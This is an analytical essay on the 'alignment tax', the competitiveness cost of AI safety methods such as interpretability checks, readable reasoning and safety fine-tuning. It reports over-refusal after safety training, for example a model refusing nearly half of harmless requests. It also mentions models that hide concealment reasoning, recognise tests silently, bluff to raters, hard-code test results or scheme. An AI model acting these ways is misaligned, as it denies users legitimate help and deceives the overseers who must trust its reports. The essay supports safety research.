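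WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei similarly called a six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also said they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. An eight-week interpretability check before deployment would use up 15% to 31% of a six-to-12-month lead.

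Actual and proposed waits vary widely. *Section 4a*, from the same outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, describes a 24-hour window for alignment testing before the model became available in Anthropic's agentic tools. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days when the new model is much more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post about Anthropic's announcements, quotes Amodei saying that holding Mythos back from February to June probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". None of these waits is a strict interpretability gate, but they give an idea of how much competitiveness one might sacrifice. The table uses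 14.5 points a year.

| Wait | Example | Movement of the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Testing window for Claude Mythos Preview | 0.04 points |
| 14 days | Anthropic's wait before research use | 0.6 points |
| 8 weeks | The gate in the example above | 2.2 points |
| 90 days | Upper end of Amodei's proposed wait | 3.6 points |
| 4 months | Anthropic's hold on Mythos | 4.8 points |

These figures overstate the loss if researchers can work while the rest of the release process continues. They can build their tools on an early version of the model and run the interpretability checks alongside other safety tests. If those tests take six weeks and the checks take eight, the checks add only two weeks, or about half a point. But the last rounds of training can change the model after researchers have examined it, so some of the work has to wait for the final version.

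Requiring checks before internal use could hurt a company's competitiveness more than requiring them before sale. If the company may use a new model for its own research during the eight-week examination, every product reaches customers eight weeks late, but the delay doesn't grow with each release. If it may not, and it needs each model to build the next, a 26-week development cycle could stretch to 34 weeks. Thirty-four weeks is an upper limit, because the previous model can still do much of the work. But the case for checking before internal use is strong, since a company's own agents may have access to its code and computers.

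Skipping the delay can leave safety questions unanswered. Anthropic had another of its models, Mythos, review the alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.7. The review noted that the evaluators had worked under time pressure and that some questions remained unexplained. A required check limited to the time left in the release schedule would do little harm to competitiveness, but it would leave the same questions open.

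### False alarms

Interpretability checks also delay safe models when researchers misread what they find. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a feature that researchers had labelled "God", which might turn out to respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. The features that Anthropic found in Claude Mythos Preview include "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". If these labels were equally imprecise, a model could trigger an alarm by processing a spy novel.

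False alarms take longer to investigate as the number of features grows. Suppose automatic labelling wrongly gives one feature in 100,000 an alarming label. With 30 million features, researchers would have 300 false leads to investigate. At a day each, this would take 20 researchers three weeks, nearly half the time a leading model typically stays at the top. With a billion features, there would be 10,000 false leads, and the same team would need two years.

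When serious flaws are rare, most alarms are also false, even if the examination is fairly accurate. For example, if 5 models in every 100 had a serious flaw, and the examination flagged 80% of flawed models and 20% of sound ones, it would flag 4 flawed models and 19 sound ones. If clearing a flagged sound model took four weeks, the average delay across all sound models would be less than a week, but a company with a sound model would face a one-in-five chance of a four-week delay.

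Companies can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before they stop a release, but they risk missing real problems. Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview show how hard it would be to set this threshold. *Section 4a* reports that interpretability methods regularly found representations of rule-breaking and concealment active when the model misbehaved, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of them. Yet the assessment found no coherent misaligned goals. A rule that disqualified any model with such representations would have blocked the release of Mythos Preview, and might block every model that understands concealment.

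### Models built to be readable

The examination would be quicker if the model were easier to understand, and Gao and colleagues tried to achieve this by changing how models are trained. Almost all of a language model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, are normally nonzero, so every neuron affects many others. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights to zero, gradually raising the share of zeros. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

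The circuits became small enough to understand in full. The circuit that matched quotation marks needed nine connections. One neuron detected quotation marks, another recorded whether they were single or double, and a later part of the network copied that record to the end of the string. Another circuit counted the brackets in nested lists by averaging a signal over all the text so far. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close the brackets wrongly, and it did. Very long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability.

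According to Gao and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. They conclude that such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. If an ordinary model's answer costs one cent, the sparse model's would cost between $1 and $10. Applying the same factors to a $500 million training run would raise its cost to between $50 billion and $500 billion. The table instead holds the training budget fixed and converts the factors into a delay, using the formula and growth rates from the first section.

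| Yearly growth | 100 times the computing | 1,000 times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| Compute 5x | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| Compute 5x, efficiency 3x | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |
| Compute 5x, efficiency 10x | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |

Even the shortest delay in the table is several times the length of an eight-week gate. The penalty at the frontier could be different, because the factors come from small models and the researchers have not been able to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They see a lot of room to make training more efficient, but expect fundamental limits to keep sparse models well behind ordinary ones. Leike would accept a 100-fold tax for alignment research, which would just about cover the low end of the range.

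A developer who accepted this loss of competitiveness would still get only a partly readable model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes an automatic method for explaining single weights. The method found explanations for up to 20–30% of the nonzero weights that mattered most to predictions in sparse models, compared with 0–3% in ordinary ones.

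Gao and colleagues suggest a cheaper use of the method. The developer keeps the ordinary model as the product and trains a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal activity, so that researchers can study the sparse model to learn about the ordinary one. In one test, they changed how the sparse model represented a string's opening quotation mark and carried the change across a bridge, which made the ordinary model much more likely to close the string with the wrong mark. Customers would pay nothing extra per answer, and developers could limit the sparse model to a narrow subject, such as deception. The evidence so far covers only a couple of simple tasks on a four-layer model, which is too little to estimate what a bridge to a frontier model would cost.

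### Keeping written reasoning readable

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can check it without access to the model's internals. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for what developers give up to keep that reasoning informative. Developers can make this tradeoff by using a smaller model that reasons at length instead of a larger one that reasons briefly. The two may be equally good at a task, but the longer reasoning usually gives a monitor more information.

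If the smaller model cost half as much per word but needed three times as many words to reach the same score, each answer would cost 1.5 times as much, a tax of 50% by Leike's measure. Answers would also take longer unless the smaller model wrote fast enough to make up for the extra length. A company could limit the expense by using the smaller model only for dangerous tasks, such as running an agent with access to the company's servers.

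Training a model to reason readably can also slightly reduce its performance, as DeepSeek found with R1. Rewarding reasoning merely for looking good would defeat the purpose, since the model could learn to write acceptable reasoning while doing something else.

The tax may rise as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that insisted on the older model's level of monitorability might have to give up some of the newer model's abilities, which would be a much greater loss than having to generate a few extra words per answer.

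### Whether the findings would justify the wait

Sceptics doubt that developers can learn enough from examining a model's internals to justify weeks of delay. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, once believed the field offered a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI, but has since argued against that view. His colleagues there have also reported negative results with sparse autoencoders. In Astral Codex Ten's account of the field's disappointment in 2024 and 2025, methods that had worked on very simple models failed on real ones, and teams that mapped the features of the same model got different results. On practical tasks such as lie detection, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

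These results weaken the case for a strict gate, but they also suggest that part of it could be cheap. If a linear probe detects lies as well as a sparse autoencoder does, a developer can run the probe instead of the more expensive autoencoder. However, a probe can't find problems that nobody thought to look for, and finding those is what Amodei most wants from a brain scan.

The newer tools are better suited to open-ended searches. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder to find that Claude recognised tests without saying so, which changes how much the tests prove. The autoencoder's training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward descriptions that are true or easy to interpret, so the researchers confirmed their findings with independent methods. A pre-deployment requirement would have to cover the cost of that confirmation too.

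Whether an interpretability check is worth delaying a release depends partly on how many flaws it would catch and how much damage they would do. As a rough example, suppose a new model has a 2% chance of having a flaw that would cause a disaster, other tests would miss 40% of such flaws, and the check would catch a quarter of the ones they miss. The check would then prevent a disaster in 0.2% of releases. If the delay costs $500 million, the check is worthwhile only if a disaster would do more than $250 billion in damage. If the check caught three-quarters of the missed flaws, the threshold would fall to about $83 billion. People who expect a disaster to kill millions would accept the delay in either case, but a company that would bear only a small part of the damage might not.

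Lindsey replies to the sceptics that the share of flaws missed by tests of behaviour and written reasoning, 40% here, will probably rise as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Looking inside models would then become more valuable even if the tools didn't improve. If other tests missed 80% of flaws, the first threshold would halve to $125 billion. Lindsey adds that developers need interpretability to investigate misbehaviour after the fact, because it often matters what the model was "thinking" when it acted. That is a good reason to build the tools, but such investigations don't require a company to hold back a release.

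Amodei also argued that even partial progress helps, since each advance makes it easier to diagnose a model's problems. This supports examining models before release, as Anthropic does. It gives less support to requiring a clean scan before release, because a developer who relies on the scan needs to know how often it misses something. Lindsey writes that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term effort to understand models completely, towards monitoring and investigating bad behaviour within six to 18 months. The team made this change just before the year in which Amodei had hoped to detect most problems reliably, which suggests that a scan good enough to clear a frontier model is not close.

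## Safety methods said to improve usefulness

Some researchers claim that certain safety methods, unlike an inspection before release, which takes time and usually gives customers no visible benefit, have a negative alignment tax. This means that the method makes a system more useful or cheaper, so a developer who skips it falls behind. Lightman and colleagues made this claim for step-by-step rewards, Bengio expects a Scientist AI to be at least as capable as an ordinary model, and a coding agent trained with MONA beat an ordinarily trained one on held-out tests. If such claims hold for powerful systems, companies will adopt the safer design out of self-interest.

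### Versions of the claim

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, a post by the technology company AE Studio, argues that a safe method can produce the better product. It disputes the view in *Alignment Tax* that zero is the best possible tax. A tax of zero gives companies no pressing reason to switch to the safe method, whereas with a negative tax, competition pushes them all towards it.

AE Studio expects trade-offs between safety and usefulness to remain, but argues that better methods can improve both. Suppose an ordinary method gives a model 60 points for usefulness and 50 for safety, and a better method gives it 70 for each. A developer using the better method may still have to choose between 72 and 66 or 68 and 74, but either option is more useful and safer than the ordinary method. The post's main example is training with human feedback, which the leading companies all adopted because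 it made their models more useful. AE Studio also hopes that developers can build AI whose own goals include the interests of others, though the post doesn't describe a working system.

Another version is that customers will pay for reliability. Its advocates use the term "alignment windfalls" for investments that a company expects both to help make future transformative AI safe and to raise its profits within three to 12 months. By this definition, a safety method that takes two years to pay for itself is still a tax. Their favourite example is Elicit, the research assistant that Ought was building. Its users stake their reputations on what it tells them, so a merely plausible answer is nearly worthless to them. Elicit divides a research task into small steps and lets people check each one. The steps are modelled on the systematic reviews that scientists use to survey all the studies on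 a question.

The remaining version of the claim is that safety research improves capability as a by-product. *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* argues that such research is probably key to keeping a competitive edge. A similar argument on LessWrong is that customers don't want agents that leak personal data or write code that just hard-codes the expected test results. In *ceselder's shortform*, ceselder accepts part of this but doubts that interpretability research, or work to stop models from scheming, makes AI more profitable. This exception is serious because a scheming model could satisfy its customers for years.

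### Human feedback as the test case

To train a model with human feedback, developers ask people to compare pairs of answers, then use their choices to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. Before this became standard, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) tried simpler methods, such as showing a model sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They found the benefits grew with model size, and that large models did not lose performance.

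Bai and colleagues (2022), also at Anthropic, then used human feedback to train models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The small models became much worse at a range of language tests. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, improved on questions without worked examples and did equally well on questions with them. Small experiments overstated how much this method reduces competitiveness, whereas the LSTM comparison suggested that they would understate it. It is therefore hard to predict in which direction small experiments will mislead for a new safety method.

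OpenAI's InstructGPT showed the same mixture of gains and losses in one model. Evaluators preferred the 175-billion-parameter version to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given worked examples to imitate. But the training made the model worse at reading comprehension and at translating from French. OpenAI reversed much of these losses by mixing some ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning, though the model still scored below GPT-3 on several tests.

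Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT added about 1.8% to the computing used for pretraining. Pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion calculations a second for a whole day), while InstructGPT's supervised stage took about 5 and its RL stage 60. Leike's estimate of 5–20% is higher because it also includes staff and labellers.

Later work found similar losses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which human feedback weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy they tried was model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model, but a slight loss remained. The benefits of human feedback clearly outweighed such losses in chatbots, which is why companies use it, but they might not have for a company that only sold translations.

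### The safety tax on reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a much larger loss in models that reason at length before answering. The researchers took a 32-billion-parameter model already trained to reason and fine-tuned it on 1,000 example responses to harmful questions. In one set, DirectRefusal, the model's only thought is "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. In the other, SafeChain, the model reasons at length before it refuses. The table shows the model's average score on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of harmful questions it answered harmfully.

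| Version of the model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then fine-tuned on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then fine-tuned on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The safest version, trained with DirectRefusal, reasoned worse than the model did before its reasoning training. The DirectRefusal training took only ten minutes on eight chips, or about $4 at $3 per chip-hour. An estimate that counted only this expense would miss the loss in reasoning ability.

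When Huang and colleagues used SafeChain on another model, LIMO32B, its score on graduate-level science questions fell by eight points and it gave slightly more harmful answers. A third model, based on DeepSeek's, lost only one point. Huang and colleagues suspected that examples resembling a model's own output lower its score less, since SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested that suspicion in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. The two papers share an author, so the confirmation is not fully independent. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on three safety datasets cut its average reasoning score from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7%. When the model rewrote the examples in its own words before training, it scored between 42.3% and 48.7%, still at least nine points below the original.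 Ten examples were enough to teach the model to refuse effectively, which suggests that it already had this ability.

### Attempts to remove the tax

A model that can already refuse harmful requests can help write its own safety training data. *ThinkSafe* (2026) instructs the model to refuse harmful requests, then trains it on the answers it gives. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) corrects the model while it writes. It gives a safety instruction to a frozen copy of the model and trains the model to bring its probabilities for each next word closer to the copy's. Their probabilities differ most in about the first ten words of an answer, where the model either begins to comply ("Sure") or refuses, so most of the correction falls there and the rest of the model's reasoning changes less.

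The next table compares five models before and after this training. The refusals are for harmless requests of a fairly ordinary kind.

| Model and parameters | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 65.9% → 15.4% | 0.2% → 7.6% | 51.7 → 48.0 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 49.2% → 3.9% | 0% → 20.8% | 71.4 → 72.0 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 27.3% → 1.9% | 0.5% → 11.3% | 84.0 → 86.6 |
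| R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | 73.3% → 32.3% | 0.5% → 8.7% | 61.2 → 60.9 |
| R1-Distill, 8 billion | 54.8% → 8.8% | 0.5% → 8.1% | 73.0 → 71.8 |

Two of the five averages rose, but only because those models did better on coding tests. Both got slightly worse at mathematics and science. The coding gain may be partly due to the test itself, because training the larger of the two models on SafeChain also raised one of its coding scores by almost ten points.

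The 2025 paper left open whether RL would do less damage than fine-tuning on examples. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) found that it does. After the researchers rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for safe answers, it went from refusing 26% of risky requests on one benchmark to refusing 66%. All four of its reasoning scores also rose a little. The largest gain was 3.2 points on the 2024 AIME, or about one more of the 30 problems. An 8-billion-parameter model also kept or improved three of its four scores. The researchers did not test larger models or deliberate attacks. They mostly measured responses to harmful requests, so the study provides little evidence of how often the models refuse harmless ones.

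*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains a model on safety and reasoning problems together and removes any part of a safety update that would undo gains in reasoning. Suppose the model had only two parameters, and that reasoning practice would move them by (1, 0) and safety practice by (−0.6, 0.8). The −0.6 would undo some of the reasoning gain, so the method replaces it with 0 and moves the parameters by (0, 0.8) for safety. This protects reasoning only approximately, with an error that grows with the square of the step size.

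Sun and colleagues say that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax. The average score on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests rose from 45.9 to 47.4 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for a 7-billion-parameter model, and rose from 73.4 to 73.8 for a 14-billion-parameter model. On the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, the score on a knowledge test fell from 86.6 to 85.3. These changes are small, especially compared with the 31-point drop caused by DirectRefusal.

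But the 7-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on harmless requests that merely look dangerous rose from 4.7% to 47.7%. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.3%. The model's safety scores show that the version with the reasoning result of 64.8 is the one that refused nearly half of these requests. A customer asking how to kill a computer process might be refused even if the model was as good at mathematics as before.

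The 2026 research therefore reverses part of the 2025 result. Careful training can bring the loss on reasoning tests close to zero, at least in small models, but there is little sign that it raises scores above their level before the training. The reasoning tests also don't measure the usefulness lost when models refuse more harmless requests.

### A weak baseline

Fu and colleagues report that their method improves reasoning by an average of three points relative to ThinkSafe, but reasoning falls by an average of 0.4 points relative to the untreated models. The first figure is relevant to a company that has already decided to do safety training, and the second to a company deciding whether to do any.

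The gain in AE Studio's comparison of GPT-4 with its pretrained version may come entirely from learning to answer questions, not from learning to refuse some of them. Leike noted the same weakness in the InstructGPT result. One reader's comment on *The case for a negative alignment tax* suggests that a model trained with raters who judged only helpfulness would be at least as capable.

The same comment gives the example of an agent that predicts the consequences of an action before taking it. Checking whether the action will work and what it will cost makes the agent better. Adding an ethics check takes slightly longer, so that check has a small positive tax even though the agent as a whole has improved. Another reader points out that the baseline should include the best alternative use of the money. If $10 million spent on a safety method raises a model's score by two points, and the same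 sum spent on ordinary training would raise it by three, the safety method still has a tax of one point.

### Capability gains counted as safety gains

A model that ignores instructions is neither useful nor aligned, so teaching it to follow them improves both qualities. In a third reader's example of a positive tax, the pretrained model would sometimes write professional code with a deliberately hidden backdoor, while the trained one would reliably write amateurish code without any. GPT-4's pretrained version was mostly hard to use, so making it easier to use was poor evidence about how much competitiveness a developer would lose by removing dangerous intentions.

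A more general objection is that safety work can make AI more useful on average without reducing the extra difficulty of building a safe transformative AI instead of a dangerous one. For example, if the safe kind takes two years longer to build and safety research brings both kinds forward by six months, the gap is still two years. *What just happened?* makes a historical version of this objection, that alignment researchers helped the three leading companies advance towards powerful AI in the name of safety.

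AE Studio agrees that a capability gain alone isn't good news. It wants methods that improve safety and capability so much that companies drop other ways of getting the same capability. *The case for a negative alignment tax* also reports broad support among researchers for pursuing the two together. In AE Studio's survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% disagreed with the statement that alignment research should not be done if it has some probability of advancing capabilities. A comment on the post notes that this statement was so extreme that even quite cautious researchers might reject it.

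Better reasoning does not by itself make a model safer. AE Studio argued that rewarding each step of reasoning improves both capability and safety, and cited as its strongest evidence OpenAI's o1, which resisted attempts to get around its safeguards much better than its predecessor. But OpenAI did not say whether it had trained o1 that way. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) switched the reasoning mode of Qwen3 models on and off without changing their weights. With reasoning on, the rate of unsafe answers rose by 1.7 to 9.1 points across all four model sizes. A company that never ran this test could sell the reasoning mode as an improvement in every respect.

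### Gains that depend on what supervisors can judge

Human feedback rewards the answers raters approve of, so it improves a model only as far as raters can recognise a good answer. Suppose raters give a correct answer 9 points, an honest "I don't know" 5, and a wrong answer 2 if they notice the mistake and 9 if they don't. When the model doesn't know the answer, bluffing scores 9 − 7c on average, where c is the chance that raters catch the mistake. If they catch 90% of mistakes, bluffing scores 2.7 and the model learns to admit ignorance. If they catch 30%, it scores 6.9 and the model learns to bluff. Bluffing scores higher than admitting ignorance whenever raters catch fewer than about 57% of mistakes, and the ratings would not reveal the problem because they would keep rising as the model learned to bluff.

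One of AE Studio's critics argues that human feedback makes the alignment problem worse, because it hides failures and makes AI more profitable to build. As an example, the critic says developers can use human feedback to train a program that removes spam or one that writes it, and that the second is easier. AE Studio replies that without human feedback, current models would explain to anyone how to make anthrax or build bombs. Each is probably right about a different kind of system. Human feedback does make today's chatbots safer, since raters can recognise instructions for a bomb, but this is weak evidence that it would do the same for agents whose work nobody can fully check.

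Elicit's approach could last longer, because people can judge a small step even when they can't judge the whole result. Its customers also want to see those steps. This advantage would disappear if a less transparent competitor became accurate enough that customers stopped looking at the steps.

### Why a profitable method would need advocates

Wiblin doubted Scientist AI because companies might be expected to find a commercially worthwhile safety method without help. According to the windfall argument, however, companies choose only among the methods they know. Start-ups make many small changes and judge them within a month or two, so they rarely try something that would need a year to show its value. A company that does find a windfall has a reason to keep it secret. Academic researchers would publish it, but often lack the data and computing power to discover it.

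Even a company that knows about a promising method may rationally decide not to try it. If trying it costs $20 million and has a one-in-ten chance of earning the company $100 million, the expected return is only $10 million, so the company loses money on average. If five companies could each earn $100 million from a success, their combined expected return would be $50 million, well above the cost. A non-profit or university that publishes what it learns can therefore justify the attempt when no single company can.

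Advocates such as Ought also worry that whichever kind of system is established first will be hard to displace, since developers build their data, tools and expertise around it. Outcome-based RL has had that advantage since at least DeepSeek's R1. A process-based method that would have been competitive with equal investment may now look worse because it has received much less, and a company comparing the two today would be right to choose the established one.

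Human feedback didn't face this obstacle. It worked on models that companies already had, needed little extra computing, and made a difference that users noticed within minutes. A method that prevents rare disasters, or failures that customers can't see, lacks that last advantage, however good it is.

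## Judgements that rank several designs at once

Most estimates of competitiveness cost come from people who compared one design, often their own, with a baseline they chose. A few researchers have instead compared several designs using the same criteria. Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, did this in May 2020.

### Hubinger's two tests

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* applies two tests of safety and two of competitiveness to each proposal. A proposal is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could train the system that way without losing the lead. It is performance-competitive if the finished system could do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. Hubinger relied on argument rather than experiments, and often concluded that the answer depended on something nobody knew yet. He had no product to promote, but he had previously written about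 relaxed adversarial training, a technique that five of the proposals use.

The proposal most like MONA is approval-based amplification. A person and the current model together score the next model's answers, and the next model is rewarded only for that immediate approval. Hubinger thought this could be more competitive than training a model to copy human answers, because people usually find it easier to judge an idea than to think of one. But the model might learn to produce ideas that only sound convincing, and if their flaws took years to appear, the method would look more competitive than it was. He also thought that rewards for later results could teach long-term strategies that approval for single steps might not.

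In microscope AI, an idea that Hubinger credits to the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, developers train a predictor, check that it isn't pursuing goals, and use interpretability tools to extract what it has learned. They don't use the model's answers. For example, a model trained on medical records might have learned a link between two diseases, which doctors could then investigate. Hubinger expected the predictor to be cheap enough to train, given the success of GPT-2, but didn't know how much the extraction would cost.

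He was less sure about performance. Microscope AI can't make large numbers of routine decisions for which hiring people would be too expensive. It could be good enough if advanced AI were mainly used for a few important decisions, such as those in running a company or doing AI research. Some customers might even pay more to have a person make the decision.

STEM AI learns only from science, engineering and mathematics, so that it knows too little about people to manipulate them. Hubinger recognised that this would rule out many uses, but thought advances in protein folding or nanotechnology could be worth more than anything other kinds of AI offered. His main concern was that STEM AI couldn't help with alignment, which requires thinking about people. It might therefore make dangerous AI easier to build without making it easier to control.

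He also considered narrow agents, each trained on human feedback for a single kind of task and designed to stop in unfamiliar situations. People only have to rate the agents' behaviour, which is easier than demonstrating it. He thought their performance competitiveness would depend on whether general-purpose systems turned out to be feasible and economically necessary.

### Premises that later events changed

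Hubinger left open whether powerful AI would need RL, and worried that RL in complex environments would be very expensive. Companies have since made RL affordable by applying it to models already pretrained on text, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. Designs without RL therefore face stronger competition than in 2020.

His case for microscope AI has also weakened. Predictors became as capable as he expected, but extracting their knowledge remains slow, and the sparse models that make it easier are too expensive to reach the frontier. Companies also want AI for large amounts of routine work, not just a few important decisions. In the Bun port, for example, agents changed code far faster than a person could read it.

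The evidence on STEM AI is mixed. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, count AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as superhuman at its task. This supports Hubinger's view that a narrow scientific system can be very valuable. But DeepSeek's mathematical reasoners started as general language models, which learn a lot about people from their training text. A developer that excluded such text would need another way to reach the same ability. General-purpose systems have also proved feasible, which removes one of the conditions under which Hubinger thought narrow agents might be competitive.

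### Google DeepMind's comparison

Shah and colleagues set out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from AI in their paper. They had more practical experience of frontier models than Hubinger did in 2020, but they also had more at stake, because their employer would have to pay for any design they recommended and some of them (Farquhar, Varma and Lindner) had helped create MONA.

They think very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they favour measures that developers can quickly add to current training methods. This puts designs that need a new kind of training at a disadvantage before anyone compares their costs. They describe formal methods as uncertain research that could prove useful over a longer period. The table gives their judgements on four ways of making a system safer.

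| Design | Expected effect on competitiveness | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Limited autonomy, with people issuing the commands | Some overhead, but arguably little lost value | Drexler's argument that most valuable tasks rarely need full autonomy |
| Agents that deliberately avoid the highest-scoring plan | A significant loss, probably too large to be worthwhile | Argument |
| Short-horizon training with approval | Some loss, possibly small enough to be competitive | The MONA experiments |
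| Reasoning that people can read | Improves performance now, but may become costly | Experience with current models |

One design in the second row is the quantilizer, which picks at random from its best-scoring plans. Suppose the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans is a cheat. An ordinary agent would choose it every time, while a quantilizer picking from the top 100 would choose it 1% of the time. But when the highest-scoring plan is honest and excellent, the quantilizer would miss it 99% of the time. Shah and colleagues expect the quantilizer to be uncompetitive because it restricts the agent's planning on every task.

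Shah and colleagues also write that they know of no alternative, even an immature one, that comes close to competing with the current approach to building AI. Their two examples of alternatives are digital copies of human minds and systems that make little use of machine learning, so this is not a direct judgement on Scientist AI. Some of their reasons still apply to it, mainly that switching could waste what companies have invested in staff and data centres for the current approach. But they acknowledge that the rising price of frontier training gives companies a reason to look for something cheaper.

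### Seven techniques and their failure modes

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, rated seven techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail to provide safety. The conditions include sudden jumps in capability, early deception, collusion between AI systems, and developers being unwilling or unable to bear the safety tax. Their extreme example of the last condition is a proposal to build only AI as weak as that of 2010, which would be safe but which few developers would accept. Dung and Mai are academics at German universities and call their analysis exploratory.

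| Technique | Safety tax likely to prevent its use? | Other failure conditions that apply, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | 5 |
| AI feedback based on written rules | No | 6 |
| A weaker supervisor training a stronger model | No | 6 |
| Debate between AI systems before a judge | Unclear | 5 |
| Adjusting a model's internal representations | No | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Yes | 0, with 2 unclear |
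| Iterated amplification | Yes | 1 |

Iterated amplification is expensive because people have to break each task into parts that weaker AI systems can solve, then train a stronger system on the results. Dung and Mai reject Scientist AI because they expect it to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. They offer no measurements, and they wrote before Bengio and colleagues argued in 2026 that a Scientist AI need not be weaker.

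The table makes the two high-tax techniques look the safest, but it doesn't always match the paper's text. The table rates iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, while the text says it may be prone to both. For Scientist AI, the table marks sudden jumps in capability as unclear, but the text calls them a failure condition. The paper gives adjusting internal representations a low tax in one place and a moderate tax in another. The ratings are therefore useful as a list of possible problems, but too uncertain to decide between designs with similar ratings.

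Dung and Mai also give a reason not to choose designs only by how little they reduce competitiveness. Suppose a technique with a small competitive penalty fails 10% of the time. Adding another such technique that fails in exactly the same situations leaves the risk at 10%. Adding one with a large penalty that fails 30% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, cuts the risk to 3%. A developer that already uses the techniques with small penalties may therefore gain more from a design with a large penalty, even if it is less reliable by itself.

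### Reviews and surveys

Larger reviews involve many more experts but give less information about competitiveness. More than 90 people, led by Bengio, wrote the latest edition of the best-known one, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Bengio invented Scientist AI, so he has a stake in any comparison of designs. The 2025 edition, which Dung and Mai quote, concluded that no current method could reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs. That conclusion is about whether existing methods work, and doesn't indicate how much competitiveness a better one would sacrifice.

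*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Its priorities for AI agents in the economy include confining them to controlled environments, monitoring them as they run, and being able to intervene. These measures make agents safer without replacing them with AI advisers. The contributors expect this work to help companies sell agents, because doubts about reliability and security are among the main obstacles to adoption.

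*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) covers far more approaches. For each one, it describes how the research is supposed to reduce risk, names some of the people involved and estimates how many people work on it full time. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and were rarely specialists in the subject. Staff numbers depend on funding and fashion as well as on what researchers think companies would adopt.

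In *Expert Survey* (2025), respondents rated research directions for importance and for how likely work on them was to make progress. Eight of the ten highest-rated directions concerned preparing for dangerous capabilities, and six of those eight were about improving evaluations. These ratings can't replace estimates of competitiveness, because a direction can be a good use of research money even if no company would give up performance to use the result.

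A broad poll of AI experts might not help much either, because judging a safe design's competitiveness takes knowledge of both AI safety and machine learning engineering. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 experts, only about ten of them in AI safety. Most were unfamiliar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. The safety researchers knew such ideas better but were slightly less familiar with machine learning engineering.

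### Agreement among a small group

Researchers who compare several designs broadly agree that a developer would lose competitiveness by abandoning the current way of training frontier models. Dung and Mai expect private companies to avoid Scientist AI and iterated amplification because they fear falling behind, and Shah and colleagues see no rival approach that comes close. Dung and Mai add in a footnote that provably safe systems may perform too poorly for anyone to use. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that guaranteed-safe AI may be necessary anyway, given the limits of other methods. Both views could be right, because companies may not voluntarily choose an uncompetitive design even if it is necessary for safety.

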